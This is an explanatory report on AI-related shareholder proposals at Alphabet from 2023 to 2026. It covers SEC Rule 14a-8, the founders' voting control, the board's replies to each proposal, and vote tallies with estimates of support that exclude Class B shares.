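# AI-related shareholder proposals at Alphabet, 2023 to 2025, and how Norges Bank voted

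## How do shareholder proposals work at Alphabet, and who controls the vote?

Alphabet, the parent company of Google, holds its annual meeting each June. Shareholders elect the board of directors, approve the auditor, and vote on resolutions that shareholders have proposed. Between 2023 and 2025, several of those resolutions concerned artificial intelligence. In 2023, investors asked the company to disclose more about its algorithms. In 2024, they asked about AI-generated misinformation, AI-driven advertising and the board's oversight of AI. In 2025, they asked again about AI-driven advertising, and also about the data Alphabet uses to train its models. The board opposed all of these proposals, and all failed.

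Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold more than half of Alphabet's votes, so the results of shareholder proposals were never in much doubt. The tallies still show what other investors want, and a few large investors publish the reasons for their votes. One is Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM), the part of Norway's central bank that runs the country's sovereign wealth fund, the Government Pension Fund Global. NBIM announces its planned votes five days before a meeting.

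### From filing to ballot

A shareholder proposal reaches the ballot through Rule 14a-8, a regulation of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises US stock markets. Most shareholders never attend a meeting. They rely on the papers the company sends them and vote by proxy, authorizing someone else to cast their votes as instructed. The SEC adopted the first version of the rule in 1942. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2026), the agency reasoned that a company misleads shareholders if it asks for their proxies and leaves out a proposal it knows is coming.

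An investor needs only a small holding to file a shareholder proposal. Under the SEC's rule, *Shareholder proposals*, an investor qualifies with $2,000 of stock held for three years, $15,000 held for two, or $25,000 held for one. Only stock that can vote on the proposal counts, so Alphabet's non-voting shares do not qualify their owners. Several investors may file together, but each must meet a threshold alone, according to the SEC's *Procedural Requirements and Resubmission Thresholds under Exchange Act Rule 14a-8* (2020). Each filer may submit one proposal per meeting, with a limit of 500 words including the supporting argument. The filer must also offer to meet the company and must keep the stock until the vote. Alphabet's *Notice of 2024 Annual Meeting of Stockholders and Proxy Statement* (2024) set a deadline of December 27, 2024 for proposals to the June 2025 meeting.

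A company can keep a proposal off the ballot only for a reason the rule recognizes. One such reason is a procedural defect, though the company must first give the filer 14 days to fix any defect that can be fixed. The rule also lists thirteen substantive grounds, several of which could plausibly apply to a request about AI: the matter belongs to the company's "ordinary business operations", the company has already done most of what the filer wants, or another proposal on the same ballot covers the same thing. The company must send its reasons to the SEC at least 80 days before it files its final papers for the meeting, and it bears the burden of persuasion.

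For decades, companies sent those reasons with a request for a "no-action letter", an assurance that SEC staff would not recommend enforcement action if the company left out the proposal. These letters are not binding, the Congressional Research Service notes, but in practice they strongly influenced which proposals came to a vote.

Proposals that survive go into the proxy statement, the document that Alphabet sends shareholders before the meeting. The board may print an opposition statement beside each one, explaining why shareholders should vote against it. The filer normally sees that statement at least 30 days before the company files the final proxy statement, and can complain to the SEC if it is materially false or misleading. Alphabet's board recommended a vote against all twelve shareholder proposals in 2024, and Alphabet's *Notice of 2025 Annual Meeting of Stockholders and Proxy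 Statement* (2025) recommended the same for every shareholder proposal in 2025.

Besides persuading shareholders, the board's recommendation determines how Alphabet counts shares when a shareholder returns a valid proxy card without marking a choice. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against. Alphabet does not count shares held by a broker on these items if the owner has sent no instructions.

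Filers who want to say more than the 500-word limit allows can write an exempt solicitation, a public letter filed with the SEC, to urge other shareholders to vote a certain way without collecting their votes. Large shareholders who campaign this way must file a notice with the SEC, according to the Pulitzer Center's *U.S. Regulator Proposes Another Blow to Corporate Transparency*.

The AI proposals at Alphabet were all requests, mostly for a report or an assessment. If one had won a majority, the board would have had no legal duty to act on it, though ignoring it would have been embarrassing. State corporate law gives directors the job of managing a company, and the SEC concluded long ago that shareholders generally cannot use a resolution to order directors to act. Apart from amendments to a company's bylaws, proper proposals are therefore nearly always requests. The SEC's rule treats a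 proposal worded as a recommendation as acceptable unless the company shows otherwise.

### The SEC steps back

The SEC's handling of exclusions began to change in 2025, when its staff issued Staff Legal Bulletin 14M. The guidance mainly covers the exclusion of proposals that concern ordinary business or a topic economically irrelevant to the company. Companies then submitted many more exclusion requests than in 2024, and DLA Piper's *SEC signals potentially significant changes to Rule 14a-8 shareholder proposal process* (2025) tentatively suggested that the bulletin caused the increase.

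In November 2025 the SEC staff stopped judging most companies' requests to exclude shareholder proposals for the season that ran to September 2026. A company could still get a letter of no objection solely by declaring that it had a reasonable basis for excluding a proposal. The SEC's *Updated Statement Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance's Role* (2026), issued in August, ended those letters too. Companies must still notify the SEC when they exclude a proposal, but the staff no longer reply. Of the Alphabet ballots compared here, only the 2026 one came after the November 2025 change.

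In September 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed to rescind Rule 14a-8 entirely, along with the system of exempt solicitation notices. Its main argument is that the rule exceeds the powers Congress gave the agency and intrudes on state law. In *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026), the SEC also argues that a federal rule has kept states and companies from working out their own arrangements. The Pulitzer Center reports that no US state requires companies to publish shareholder proposals in their meeting documents, so for now state law would offer little replacement for the rule.

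The shareholder advocate James McRitchie also objects to the SEC's arithmetic. In *Lobby Day*, McRitchie (2026) writes that the SEC put the savings at about $39.6 million a year, or $49,000 per proposal, and assigned no dollar value to any benefit of the rule. Comments closed on November 20. By December 1 the commissioners had not taken a final vote, though one could come before the 2027 meetings.

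### Three kinds of share

The outcome of a shareholder vote at Alphabet depends on who owns which class of shares. Class A shares trade on the stock exchange and carry one vote each. Class B shares do not trade, carry ten votes each, and belong almost entirely to insiders. Class C shares, which Alphabet uses to pay employees, trade on the exchange too, but carry no votes.

| Date of count | Class A | Class B | Class C | Class B as share of all stock | Class B as share of all votes |
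|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 9, 2024 | 5,877 million | 867 million | 5,628 million | 7.0% | 59.6% |
| April 17, 2025 | 5,820 million | 856 million | 5,459 million | 7.1% | 59.5% |
| April 6, 2026 | 5,824 million | 836 million | 5,456 million | 6.9% | 58.9% |

The 2024 counts come from that year's proxy statement, and the 2025 counts come from Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2025), a quarterly report dated nine days after the cutoff for voting at the 2025 meeting. The percentages for both years are calculated from these counts. The 2026 row comes from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis by a company that sells SEC filing data.

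The split of voting power barely changes. Owners can convert a Class B share into a Class A share at any time, giving up nine votes, which is one way the founders' control could weaken. Paying staff in Class C shares spreads ownership more widely but doesn't affect the split because those shares carry no votes.

In April 2026 Page held 27.4% of the votes and Brin 25.3%, for a total of 52.7%. A proposal passes only with more than half of the voting power that is represented at the meeting and entitled to vote on it. If Page and Brin both voted against a proposal, it would fail with 47.3% even if every other shareholder voted for it.

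The founders have even more weight at actual meetings, because some of the other shareholders don't vote. In 2026, shareholders cast about 12.4 billion votes on each proposal, and the founders held roughly 7.5 billion votes, equal to 60% of that total.

The founders probably had a majority in the earlier years as well. The number of Class B shares has been falling, which suggests that they have not been adding to their holdings. If they owned at least as many in those years as in 2026, they had at least 51% of the votes in 2024 and about 52% in 2025. Neither founder has a majority alone, so a proposal could pass over one's opposition if the other and enough of the remaining shareholders supported it.

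### The bar for coming back

Founder control also affects whether a defeated proposal can return. The SEC's rule lets a company exclude a proposal on substantially the same subject as one that appeared in its proxy materials within the preceding five calendar years, if the latest vote was within the preceding three calendar years and support at that vote was below a threshold. The threshold is 5% of votes cast if shareholders have voted on the subject once, 15% if twice, and 25% if three or more times. A filer who misses the threshold can try again once the latest vote is more than three calendar years old.

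These percentages are based on all votes cast, including the founders'. A 15% target is modest at most companies but harder to reach at Alphabet, where Class B shares carry most of the votes. In 2026 they supplied about 8.4 billion of the 12.4 billion votes, assuming that all Class B shares voted, which left about 4 billion for everyone else. If all Class B votes go against a proposal, its support has to come entirely from those 4 billion.

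| Earlier votes on the subject | Support needed at the latest vote | Rough equivalent among votes outside Class B, at 2026 turnout |
|---|---|---|
| One | 5% | 15% |
| Two | 15% | 46% |
| Three or more | 25% | 77% |

So a subject that has come up three times can drop off the ballot even with support from three quarters of the outside vote. The proposal on AI training data won 12.31% in 2025 and 12.21% in 2026, below the 15% required after two votes, so under the rule's text Alphabet could leave it out in 2027. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* concludes that the proposal can return that year, but it applies the 15% threshold "after three" years, whereas the rule counts votes.

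### The argument over equal voting

A recurring proposal asks Alphabet to give every share one vote. It won 30.63% of the vote in 2025 and 31.10% in 2026, enough to pass even the highest threshold. In 2026 the lead filers, Mercy Investment and the pension plan of NorthStar Asset Management, asked the board to make the change within seven years.

Under the principle of one share, one vote, influence over a company should match the stake in it. At Alphabet, the owners of Class A and Class C shares hold 93% of the stock but 41% of the votes. The usual reason to care about such a gap is agency costs, the losses that owners suffer when the people running a company have different interests from theirs. The Congressional Research Service cites excessive pay and empire building as examples, and describes shareholder voting as one of the checks on them. That check is weak if insiders can outvote everyone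 else. In a 2026 advisory vote on executive pay, Alphabet reported 80.75% support. Excluding Class B shares, and assuming they all voted with the board, support was an estimated 40.7%.

The board answers that the share structure gives the company strategic flexibility and that other safeguards protect investors. The flexibility argument is hard to test because there is no equal-vote version of Alphabet to compare with. A defender could cite the company's capital expenditure, which rose 74% to $91.4 billion in 2025, as a long-term investment that is easier to make when no outside shareholder can threaten the board. Net income rose 32% to $132.2 billion that year, which makes it harder to argue that the founders' control has hurt investors' returns.

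The safeguards listed in Alphabet's 2024 proxy statement are an independent chair, key committees made up only of independent directors, yearly elections for the whole board under a majority standard, and removal of directors with or without cause. The statement also commits the board to represent the interests of "the stockholders as a whole". But votes to elect or remove directors are counted the same way as all others, so the founders together can decide them. The independent directors may well use their own judgment, but they keep their seats only as long as Page and Brin allow it. The equal voting proposal also cannot pass unless at least one of the founders votes for it.

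## What did the AI proposals ask for, who filed them and why did the board oppose them?

Investors put eight AI-related proposals on Alphabet's ballots between 2023 and 2025. One sought a change to a board committee's charter, and the other seven sought more disclosure, usually a report or an independent assessment. The board opposed all eight, arguing in varying terms that its existing policies, oversight and disclosures were enough.

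| Subject | Meeting and ballot item | Filer named in the proxy statement |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm disclosure | 2023, item 12 | Trillium Asset Management, for the John Hancock ESG Large Cap Core Fund |
| Targeted advertising | 2023, item 11; 2024, item 13; 2025, item 12 | Shareholder Association for Research & Education (SHARE), for the United Church of Canada Pension Plan |
| Generative AI misinformation | 2024, item 12 | Arjuna Capital, for Stephen Schewel |
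| Discrimination in generative AI | 2025, item 10 | Inspire Investing, for William C. Cunningham |
| Data for AI training | 2025, item 11 | National Legal and Policy Center (NLPC) |
| Board oversight of AI | 2024, item 11 | Trillium ESG Global Equity Fund |

The filers' names come from Alphabet's proxy statements for the three annual meetings (Alphabet, 2023, 2024, 2025). Several proposals also had co-filers, but the statements do not name most of them.

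The filers came from both progressive and conservative investor groups. Trillium, Arjuna and SHARE belong to the responsible-investment movement and worried mostly about discrimination, privacy and false information. Inspire, a Christian investment firm, feared that AI companies would censor religious and political views. NLPC, a conservative watchdog group, feared that Alphabet would misuse people's data. Both camps raised privacy concerns, and SHARE and NLPC each complained about the cookies that let companies track people across the web.

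### Algorithm disclosure

In 2023, Trillium and its co-filers asked Alphabet to "go above and beyond its existing disclosures" by publishing information, including numbers, about its algorithmic systems. They left the details to management but suggested that the company cover how its algorithms target and deliver ads, how often they make errors, and how they affect users' speech and experiences.

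The filers argued that algorithms can discriminate or do other harm without outsiders being able to see why. They cited a 2021 investigation by The Markup, a news site, which found that Google Ads blocked advertisers from using 83.9% of social and racial justice terms. They also cited a New Zealand inquiry, which found that YouTube content had radicalized the man who killed 51 people at two Christchurch mosques in 2019. Lawmakers in the United States and Europe were already working on disclosure rules, and the filers thought greater openness would help keep the trust of users and investors.

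The board answered that Alphabet already explains in general terms what its algorithms do. It pointed to a website on how Google Search works, a quarterly report on YouTube's enforcement of its rules, and an annual report on ad safety. It argued that more detail could reveal trade secrets and help people manipulate search results. It added that academic and journalistic studies had found its services reliable and free of improper bias, but did not name any.

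The manipulation argument is persuasive for some of what Trillium wanted. If Google published exactly how it ranks pages, spammers would use the information. Error rates are different, because knowing how often a system fails does not tell anyone how to beat it. YouTube already publishes a figure of this kind, an estimate of the share of views that go to videos breaking its rules. The board mentioned that figure in the same proxy statement when it replied to a proposal on online safety.

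Trillium's request left the content to management, so Alphabet could have complied by publishing very little, and shareholders would have had no clear standard for judging the result.

### Targeted advertising

SHARE, a Canadian group that represents pension funds and other investors, brought its proposal three years in a row. It asked for an independent third party to study how Google's targeted advertising affects people's rights, known as a human rights impact assessment, and for Alphabet to publish the results by the following June.

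The wording changed more than the substance. The 2023 request covered targeted advertising in general, while the later versions specified "artificial intelligence-driven" advertising. The 2023 and 2024 versions "directed" the board to publish the assessment, while the 2025 version used the usual "requested".

SHARE based its case mainly on the scale of Alphabet's advertising, which brought in $224 billion in 2022, about 80% of the company's revenue. Alphabet uses algorithms to choose who sees which ad, and SHARE argued that this can worsen discrimination and that the tracking behind it threatens privacy. In 2019, Google had published a summary of an outside assessment of a tool that recognizes celebrities' faces, and SHARE thought an ad system that affects billions of people deserved the same scrutiny. In 2025, it added that Alphabet had announced more than 30 new ad features and products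 in a single quarter without making clear what human rights checks it had done on them. SHARE also campaigned for votes that year with its *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2025).

The board replied each time that a Human Rights Program advises product teams and checks for possible harm. It also said that advertisers cannot personalize ads using sensitive categories such as race or religion, and that in the United States and Canada, employers, landlords and lenders cannot target or exclude people by gender, age or zip code. In 2024 the board added that Google did not allow advertisers to use its generative AI tools for elections, or for sensitive fields such as finance, employment and housing.

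These rules restrict what advertisers may choose, but SHARE was also worried about what the algorithm does by itself. Even if advertisers can't target by gender, the system might still deliver a job ad mostly to men. An independent assessment of the ad business could test for that, and the board cited none. The board and SHARE disagreed over having an outsider examine the ad business and publishing the findings. The board did not object to impact assessments in general, and said elsewhere in the 2023 proxy statement that Google's human rights work includes them.

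In 2023 the board relied heavily on Privacy Sandbox in its defense. This was a project to make advertisers less dependent on tracking cookies, and the board noted that the UK's competition regulator was overseeing the work. Google later abandoned its plan to remove third-party cookies from Chrome, as NLPC pointed out in its 2025 proposal. The board's 2025 reply to SHARE did not mention Privacy Sandbox.

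Glass Lewis, a proxy adviser that sells voting recommendations to large investors, supported SHARE's 2025 proposal. Its *Proxy Paper* (2025) recommended a vote in favor because an independent review could benefit shareholders. Its profile of Alphabet lists a human rights policy but no framework for human rights due diligence. The board had told shareholders that it conducts such due diligence, so Glass Lewis evidently applied a stricter standard or wanted more public evidence.

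### Misinformation and censorship

The 2024 misinformation proposal asked Alphabet for an annual report on the risks its generative AI poses to its operations, its finances and the public by creating or spreading false information. Alphabet would also have to explain how it planned to remedy the harm and measure success.

Accounts of who led this proposal differ, but the proxy statement names Arjuna Capital, acting for the shareholder Stephen Schewel, as lead filer. Open MIC, a nonprofit that campaigns on the issue, describes itself as a co-filer in *Generative AI & Disinformation* (2024) and also filed an exempt solicitation answering the board.

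The filers pointed to the elections due in 2024 in the United States, India, Mexico and Russia. They cited a test in which a Google chat system made things up 27% of the time, the highest rate among the systems compared. They also saw a legal risk. US law has long protected internet companies from liability for what their users post, but legal experts doubted that this protection would cover text written by a company's own AI.

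In response, the board described the company's safeguards. Google tests models before release, tries to trigger bad behavior, and uses automated filters to block problematic answers. Users of its Gemini chatbot can press a button to check a response against Google Search. Election advertisers must disclose realistic synthetic content. The board also cited two reports that Alphabet produces under European rules, one on the risks its services pose to society and one on disinformation.

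The European reports are the board's best evidence, since they cover some of what the filers requested. The rest of the reply lists precautions but gives no figures on how well they work, which the filers had asked for a way to measure. *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2024), a letter to shareholders, anticipated this problem. It gave four reasons for supporting the proposal, one of which was that the proposal went beyond requesting responsible AI policies.

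Two years later, Vancity Investment Management made a different request, for a third-party assessment of what more Alphabet could do about AI-generated falsehoods. By then, NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of information, had found that Gemini spread false claims nearly 17% of the time. In Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026), the board answered that one of the company's testing teams had completed more than 350 exercises in 2025. That number reflects how much testing the team did, but doesn't measure how often the models still get things wrong. The board also named a set of tests that Google uses to measure factual accuracy, but gave no scores.

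Inspire Investing's 2025 proposal, by contrast, argued that AI companies use vague rules against "misinformation" and "hate speech" to suppress legitimate views on subjects such as COVID-19, women's sports and abortion. It cited the previous year's misinformation proposal as an example of people calling for more censorship. It also pointed to Gemini's image generator, which had produced pictures of Black founding fathers and Nazis. Inspire asked for a report on how Alphabet oversees the risk of AI bias against religious or political views, and on whether such bias could affect people's constitutional rights.

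The board pointed to a 2024 statement on the company's approach to the Gemini app, the company's annual reports on responsible AI, and its model cards, which are short documents describing how a model works and how the company tested it. According to the board, the cards cover bias and "representational harms", meaning harmful portrayals of groups of people. But in its reply the board cited no test for political or religious bias and did not explain how it oversees the issue, which was the first thing Inspire had asked.

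Inspire's legal argument was weaker than its complaint about transparency. The US Constitution's free speech protections restrain the government and generally do not require a private company's chatbot to express every view. Glass Lewis recommended a vote against the proposal.

Alphabet would have struggled to satisfy both sets of filers by changing its products, since stricter rules on false claims would have pleased Arjuna but alarmed Inspire. Publishing better evidence on what its models do would have fit both requests more easily, because neither asked for a particular content rule.

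### Data for AI training

NLPC's 2025 proposal had much the same structure as Arjuna's, although the two groups have different politics. NLPC also asked for an annual report on risks to the company and the public, the steps taken against them, and how Alphabet measures the results. Its proposal focused on risks from "unethical or improper usage of external data" in developing, training and deploying AI.

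NLPC argued that demand for good training data would lead developers to use sources they had no right to, and that Alphabet's history gave reason for concern. It cited an Irish inquiry into one of the company's AI models, a privacy lawsuit over tracking in Chrome's private browsing mode, and longstanding ties with US intelligence agencies. Only the Irish inquiry dealt directly with an AI model, while the other examples concern tracking or surveillance. NLPC was more direct in a speech, objecting that Gemini learns from data collected on Search and YouTube, whose users do not realize they are supplying it.

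The board replied that Google keeps an auditable record of all its AI models and applications, including where their data came from. Website owners can opt out of Google using their pages to train its AI. The board also cited privacy controls for users, security standards for AI systems, and reviews of the data used in new generative AI products.

If the records are as thorough as the board says, Alphabet already has much of the information that NLPC wanted. This supports the board's claim that it manages the risk, but also suggests that a report would be fairly easy to produce. The board did not say that outsiders had audited the records. The opt-out is also a limited remedy, because each website owner has to act to use it.

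Glass Lewis also supported this proposal, saying that more disclosure would help shareholders understand how Alphabet manages AI risks. In 2025 it backed proposals from one progressive filer and one conservative filer and opposed one from another conservative filer, so its recommendations did not follow political lines.

NLPC made an identical request in 2026 but changed its argument slightly to mention copyrighted works and confidential business information that users type into AI systems. The board gave almost the same answer as before and did not discuss copyright.

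### Naming AI in a committee charter

In the 2024 oversight proposal, Trillium's fund, joined by two communities of Benedictine sisters and other investors, asked the board to amend a committee charter rather than produce a report. The charter sets out the responsibilities of the board's Audit and Compliance Committee. The amendment would make the committee responsible for overseeing Alphabet's AI activities and ensuring that management fully implemented the company's AI Principles, a set of commitments published in 2018 on matters such as safety, fairness and privacy.

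The filers thought competition was making Google less careful. They cited a 2023 *New York Times* report that the company was working on generative AI tools for at least 21 kinds of personal and professional tasks, including life advice. They also cited a reviewer who called the launch of a feature connecting Google's chatbot to users' email and documents "a mess". They wrote that it was unclear how the board handled conflicts between the AI Principles and financial goals.

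The board replied that the full board discusses AI regularly and that the committee already receives reports on it. It argued that naming AI in the charter would add nothing because AI can affect every kind of risk listed there, and that broad wording lets the committee adapt as risks change. It also argued that whether an issue appears in a charter does not show how much attention the committee gives it.

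That last argument is reasonable, since directors can neglect a written duty or take an unwritten one seriously. But a few pages later, when opposing SHARE's advertising proposal, the board cited the same committee's charter as evidence of effective oversight because responsibility for human rights was "specifically codified" in it. If a written duty is reassuring for human rights, it is hard to see why it would be worthless for AI. The change would also have cost almost nothing and revealed no trade secrets, so the usual objections to a report did not apply.

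### The Risk and Compliance Committee

In October 2025 the board created a separate Risk and Compliance Committee. Under its charter, *Risk and Compliance Committee*, the committee reviews Alphabet's risk disclosures and can recommend that the board approve the appointment of executives to oversee risk or compliance. The committee resulted from an antitrust case, though it looks a little like what Trillium had requested.

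Shareholders had filed a derivative suit, on the company's behalf, against Alphabet's leaders, including Page, Brin and chief executive Sundar Pichai, over alleged monopolistic practices. Insurance Journal (2025) reported in June that Google had agreed to spend $500 million over ten years on rebuilding its compliance system. The deal included a standalone board committee to take over work from the Audit and Compliance Committee. The D&O Diary's *Alphabet Settles Antitrust-Related Derivative Suit for $500 Million* (2025) describes the new committee as a requirement of the settlement and dates the agreement on terms to April 9, 2025. The judge named the committee as one of the deal's three main elements at a July hearing, according to the transcript Alphabet (2025) posted. She entered final judgment on October 22, according to Bloomberg Government's *Alphabet Investor Suit Ends After $500 Million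 Deal for Reforms* (2025).

No source shows that the AI proposals caused the change. The closest evidence is a letter from the board's chair, John Hennessy, in the 2026 proxy statement. He links the updated committee charters to the issues raised by generative AI, but mentions neither the shareholder proposals nor the lawsuit. Investor pressure may have made directors more willing to accept a new committee, but the settlement is enough to explain the change.

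SHARE saw the reorganization as partly a step backward. Alphabet had removed civil and human rights from the committees' charters that October, SHARE wrote in a 2026 proposal, after including them since 2020. The board had cited this written duty when it opposed SHARE's advertising proposal in 2023 and 2024. SHARE asked the board to give the Audit Committee formal oversight of responsible AI and of AI risks to human rights, and said that Microsoft, eBay, Cisco and Comcast had already assigned AI oversight to a board committee. A letter supporting the proposal, published by ICCR (2026), a coalition of faith-based and other investors, stressed how quickly Alphabet's spending on AI was growing.

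SHARE also cited the lawsuit as a warning about the cost of weak AI governance. That was a stretch, because the case was about alleged monopolies, though it does illustrate more broadly that poor oversight can be expensive to fix later.

The board cited the new committee in opposing SHARE's proposal. It said the committee helps oversee legal, policy, reputational and operational risks, "including those related to AI, as needed", while the full board keeps ultimate responsibility, including for AI's human rights risks. It repeated that broad charters keep committees flexible, and added that the directors' technical expertise made specific instructions unnecessary. Shareholders had more detail than in 2024 about where AI might come up. But "as needed" lets the directors decide when the committee considers AI, whereas SHARE wanted a standing duty.

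## How much support did the proposals win?

None of the eight AI proposals came close to passing. Their reported support ranged from 0.46% to 18.56%. Without the Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, up to four may have won a majority.

| Year | Proposal | For (millions) | Against (millions) | Abstaining (millions) | Reported support | Support excluding Class B (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
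| 2023 | Targeted advertising | 2,281.4 | 10,380.6 | 169.7 | 18.02% | 59.5% |
| 2023 | Algorithm disclosure | 2,177.8 | 10,618.5 | 35.4 | 17.02% | 54.9% |
| 2024 | Board oversight of AI | 934.9 | 11,693.3 | 24.3 | 7.40% | 23.6% |
| 2024 | Generative AI misinformation | 2,222.5 | 10,395.8 | 34.2 | 17.61% | 56.3% |
| 2024 | Targeted advertising | 2,342.3 | 10,275.9 | 34.3 | 18.56% | 59.3% |
| 2025 | Discrimination in generative AI | 57.1 | 12,419.4 | 39.2 | 0.46% | 1.5% |
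| 2025 | Data for AI training | 1,540.8 | 10,905.3 | 69.5 | 12.38% | 39.6% |
| 2025 | Targeted advertising | 1,783.6 | 10,696.1 | 35.8 | 14.29% | 45.5% |

The vote counts come from Alphabet's *2023 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2023), *Form 8-K* (2024) and *Form 8-K* (2025). A Form 8-K is a notice that a company files with the SEC after a significant event. The percentages are calculated from those counts.

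SHARE's advertising proposal won the most support of any AI proposal in all three years. Inspire's proposal on discrimination won almost none, even when Class B shares are excluded. Inspire's conservative politics cannot fully explain this, because NLPC is also conservative and its data proposal won 27 times as many votes at the same meeting.

A shareholder also raised an AI proposal from the floor in 2025, asking for a report on preloading AI apps in Android. It received 342 votes for and 12.5 billion against. It was not in the proxy statement, so shareholders who voted in advance presumably had no chance to support it.

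### Why published percentages differ

Sources differ on whether they count abstentions in the total. The 2025 data proposal won 12.38% of the votes for and against, but 12.31% if the total includes the 69.5 million abstentions. The gap was largest for the 2023 advertising proposal, which drew unusually many abstentions. It won 18.02% without them and 17.78% with them.

The SEC's thresholds for resubmitting a proposal count only votes for and against, according to Proxy Preview's *Contesting Proposals at the SEC*, so the percentages in these tables exclude abstentions.

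A smaller discrepancy appears in *Report on AI data usage oversight at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, where PRI, an international network of responsible investors, lists support for the data proposal at 12.37%. The exact figure is just under 12.38%, so PRI seems to have cut off the extra digits instead of rounding.

### Taking out the Class B votes

Alphabet does not publish results by share class, so anyone who wants to know how other shareholders voted has to estimate it. The usual method assumes that every Class B share voted against the proposal, then removes those votes. Alphabet's *2024 Proxy Statement* (2024) lists 866,994,411 Class B shares, which gives the following result for that year's misinformation proposal:

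- Class B votes: 866,994,411 × 10 = 8,669,944,110
- Other votes against: 10,395,758,258 − 8,669,944,110 = 1,725,814,148
- Other votes for and against: 2,222,509,279 + 1,725,814,148 = 3,948,323,427
- Support excluding Class B: 2,222,509,279 ÷ 3,948,323,427 = 56.3%

For shareholder proposals, this method gives the highest level of support outside Class B that the totals allow, which is the opposite of the "conservative" estimate that *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* describes. If some Class B holders did not vote, other shareholders cast more of the votes against, and if some voted in favor, other shareholders cast fewer of the votes for. In either case, true support outside Class B would be lower than the estimate.

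Open MIC, which campaigned for the misinformation proposal, published a lower figure in *2024 Shareholder Votes Send Strong Message to Meta and Alphabet* (2024). It put support at 45.7% of the "independent" vote, leaving out super-voting shares held by the founders and a small group of insiders. Removing only the shares of Alphabet's directors and executive officers gives the same figure, but still counts about 92 million Class B shares, worth 921 million votes. More than half of those shares belonged to Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive.

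Whether the proposal won a majority of the other shareholders' votes depends on how those 921 million votes were used. If they all went against it, about 56% of the other shareholders' votes were in favor. If nobody cast them, the figure is about 46%. If they all went in favor, which seems unlikely, it is about 33%.

The 2024 vote on equal voting rights offers a rough check on whether all Class B votes were cast. That proposal drew 8,676 million votes against, only 6 million more than the total number of Class B votes. If every Class B share opposed it, 99.8% of the other votes were in favor. That is possible, since Class A holders had an obvious reason to want more influence, but such near-unanimity suggests that some Class B votes may not have been cast. The same may be true of the AI proposals.

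Even a perfect count of Class A votes would leave out the owners of Class C shares, which make up about 45% of the company's stock.

### Other companies and other investors

Alphabet's AI proposals won strong support in 2024 compared with AI proposals elsewhere. In *Investor Views on AI Oversight*, written for the research firm Morningstar Sustainalytics, Stewart and Meng (2025) examined 15 AI resolutions at US companies. Average "adjusted support", which excludes the votes of founders, executives, directors and strategic investors, was 30%, almost double the 16% average for 400 resolutions on environmental and social topics in the year to June 2024.

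The study puts adjusted support for Alphabet's three AI proposals from 2024 at 48% for targeted advertising, 46% for misinformation and 19% for board oversight. These figures are close to Open MIC's because the method is similar, and all are lower than the estimates that remove every Class B share. The four best-supported resolutions in the study concerned advertising or misinformation at Alphabet and Meta, but two misinformation proposals at Microsoft won only 21% and 19%.

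The data proposal came too late for the study, but by a similar calculation it won about 33% in 2025. A Microsoft proposal on where AI data comes from won 36% in December 2024, and an Apple proposal on data ethics won 12% in February 2025.

Stewart and Meng also found that the 15 European fund managers supported 77% of the AI resolutions on average, while the 20 American ones supported 30%. Support among the American firms ranged from 0% to 82%. BlackRock backed one of the 15 resolutions, and Vanguard and State Street backed none.

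These averages give each manager equal weight, but the largest American firms have far more votes at Alphabet than most managers do. Vanguard held about 494 million Class A shares, according to Alphabet's 2024 ownership table. That is more than a quarter of the estimated outside votes against the misinformation proposal, so a few large firms could have decided whether it won an outside majority.

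Managers who opposed AI resolutions often said that a company's existing policies were good enough, or that a request was too specific or burdensome. Stewart and Meng found none who said the subject didn't matter. On Alphabet's 2024 oversight proposal, even Legal & General and Schroders, two European managers, voted against because they thought the board's oversight was already adequate. Aberdeen voted in favor, reasoning that the committee's charter already listed major risks and that adding AI would take little redrafting.

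### The 2026 results

Shareholders voted again on three of the subjects in 2026, and support for two of them fell by about half, according to the vote counts in Alphabet's *2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders* (2026).

| Subject | Earlier reported support | 2026 reported support | Earlier support excluding Class B | 2026 support excluding Class B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 17.61% (2024) | 9.30% | 56.3% | 28.9% |
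| Board oversight of AI | 7.40% (2024) | 3.74% | 23.6% | 11.6% |
| Data for AI training | 12.38% (2025) | 12.26% | 39.6% | 38.2% |

A new proposal from Inspire, on water use and AI development, won 1.50%.

Open MIC's figures understate the fall in support for the misinformation proposal. *Google's AI Misinformation Risk* reports 28.9% of the independent vote for 2026, which matches the result when all Class B shares are excluded. The group's 2024 figure of 45.7% excludes only current insiders' Class B shares. Support fell from 56.3% to 28.9% if all Class B shares are excluded, or from 45.7% to about 25% if only current insiders' are.

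Part of the explanation may be a wider loss of interest in social proposals. Support for the targeted advertising proposal had already fallen from 18.56% in 2024 to 14.29% in 2025, although SHARE's request barely changed and Glass Lewis recommended a vote in favor in 2025. Support for a proposal on children's online safety also fell, from 14.2% to 9.3%, while support for equal voting hardly changed. Investors may have become less willing to back social proposals in general, without losing interest in AI specifically. Stewart and Meng described a similar recent decline in support among US managers, though they found that AI proposals were keeping their support better than most.

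The data proposal had the same filer and the same request in 2025 and 2026, and its support was almost unchanged. This also suggests that much of the decline in support on the other two subjects may have happened by 2025, when neither was on the ballot.

A general retreat by investors probably doesn't explain the whole decline. The targeted advertising proposal lost about a quarter of its support, while the misinformation and board oversight proposals each lost nearly half. Those two had new filers and different requests in 2026. Vancity asked for a third-party assessment of misinformation, which some investors may have seen as more intrusive than the company report Arjuna had requested. On oversight, Alphabet could now cite its new Risk and Compliance Committee, so investors who had thought the old arrangements adequate in 2024 had even less reason to support a change.

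### Which proposals can return?

If the SEC keeps Rule 14a-8, which it plans to rescind, Alphabet could exclude proposals on most of these subjects from its 2027 ballot. The table counts votes since 2023 and treats proposals on the same subject as one matter, even where the filer or wording changed.

| Subject | Votes | Latest support | Support needed | Excludable in 2027? | Support needed under the pre-2021 rule |
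|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted advertising | 3 | 14.29% (2025) | 25% | Yes | 10% |
| Data for AI training | 2 | 12.26% (2026) | 15% | Yes | 6% |
| Misinformation | 2 | 9.30% (2026) | 15% | Yes | 6% |
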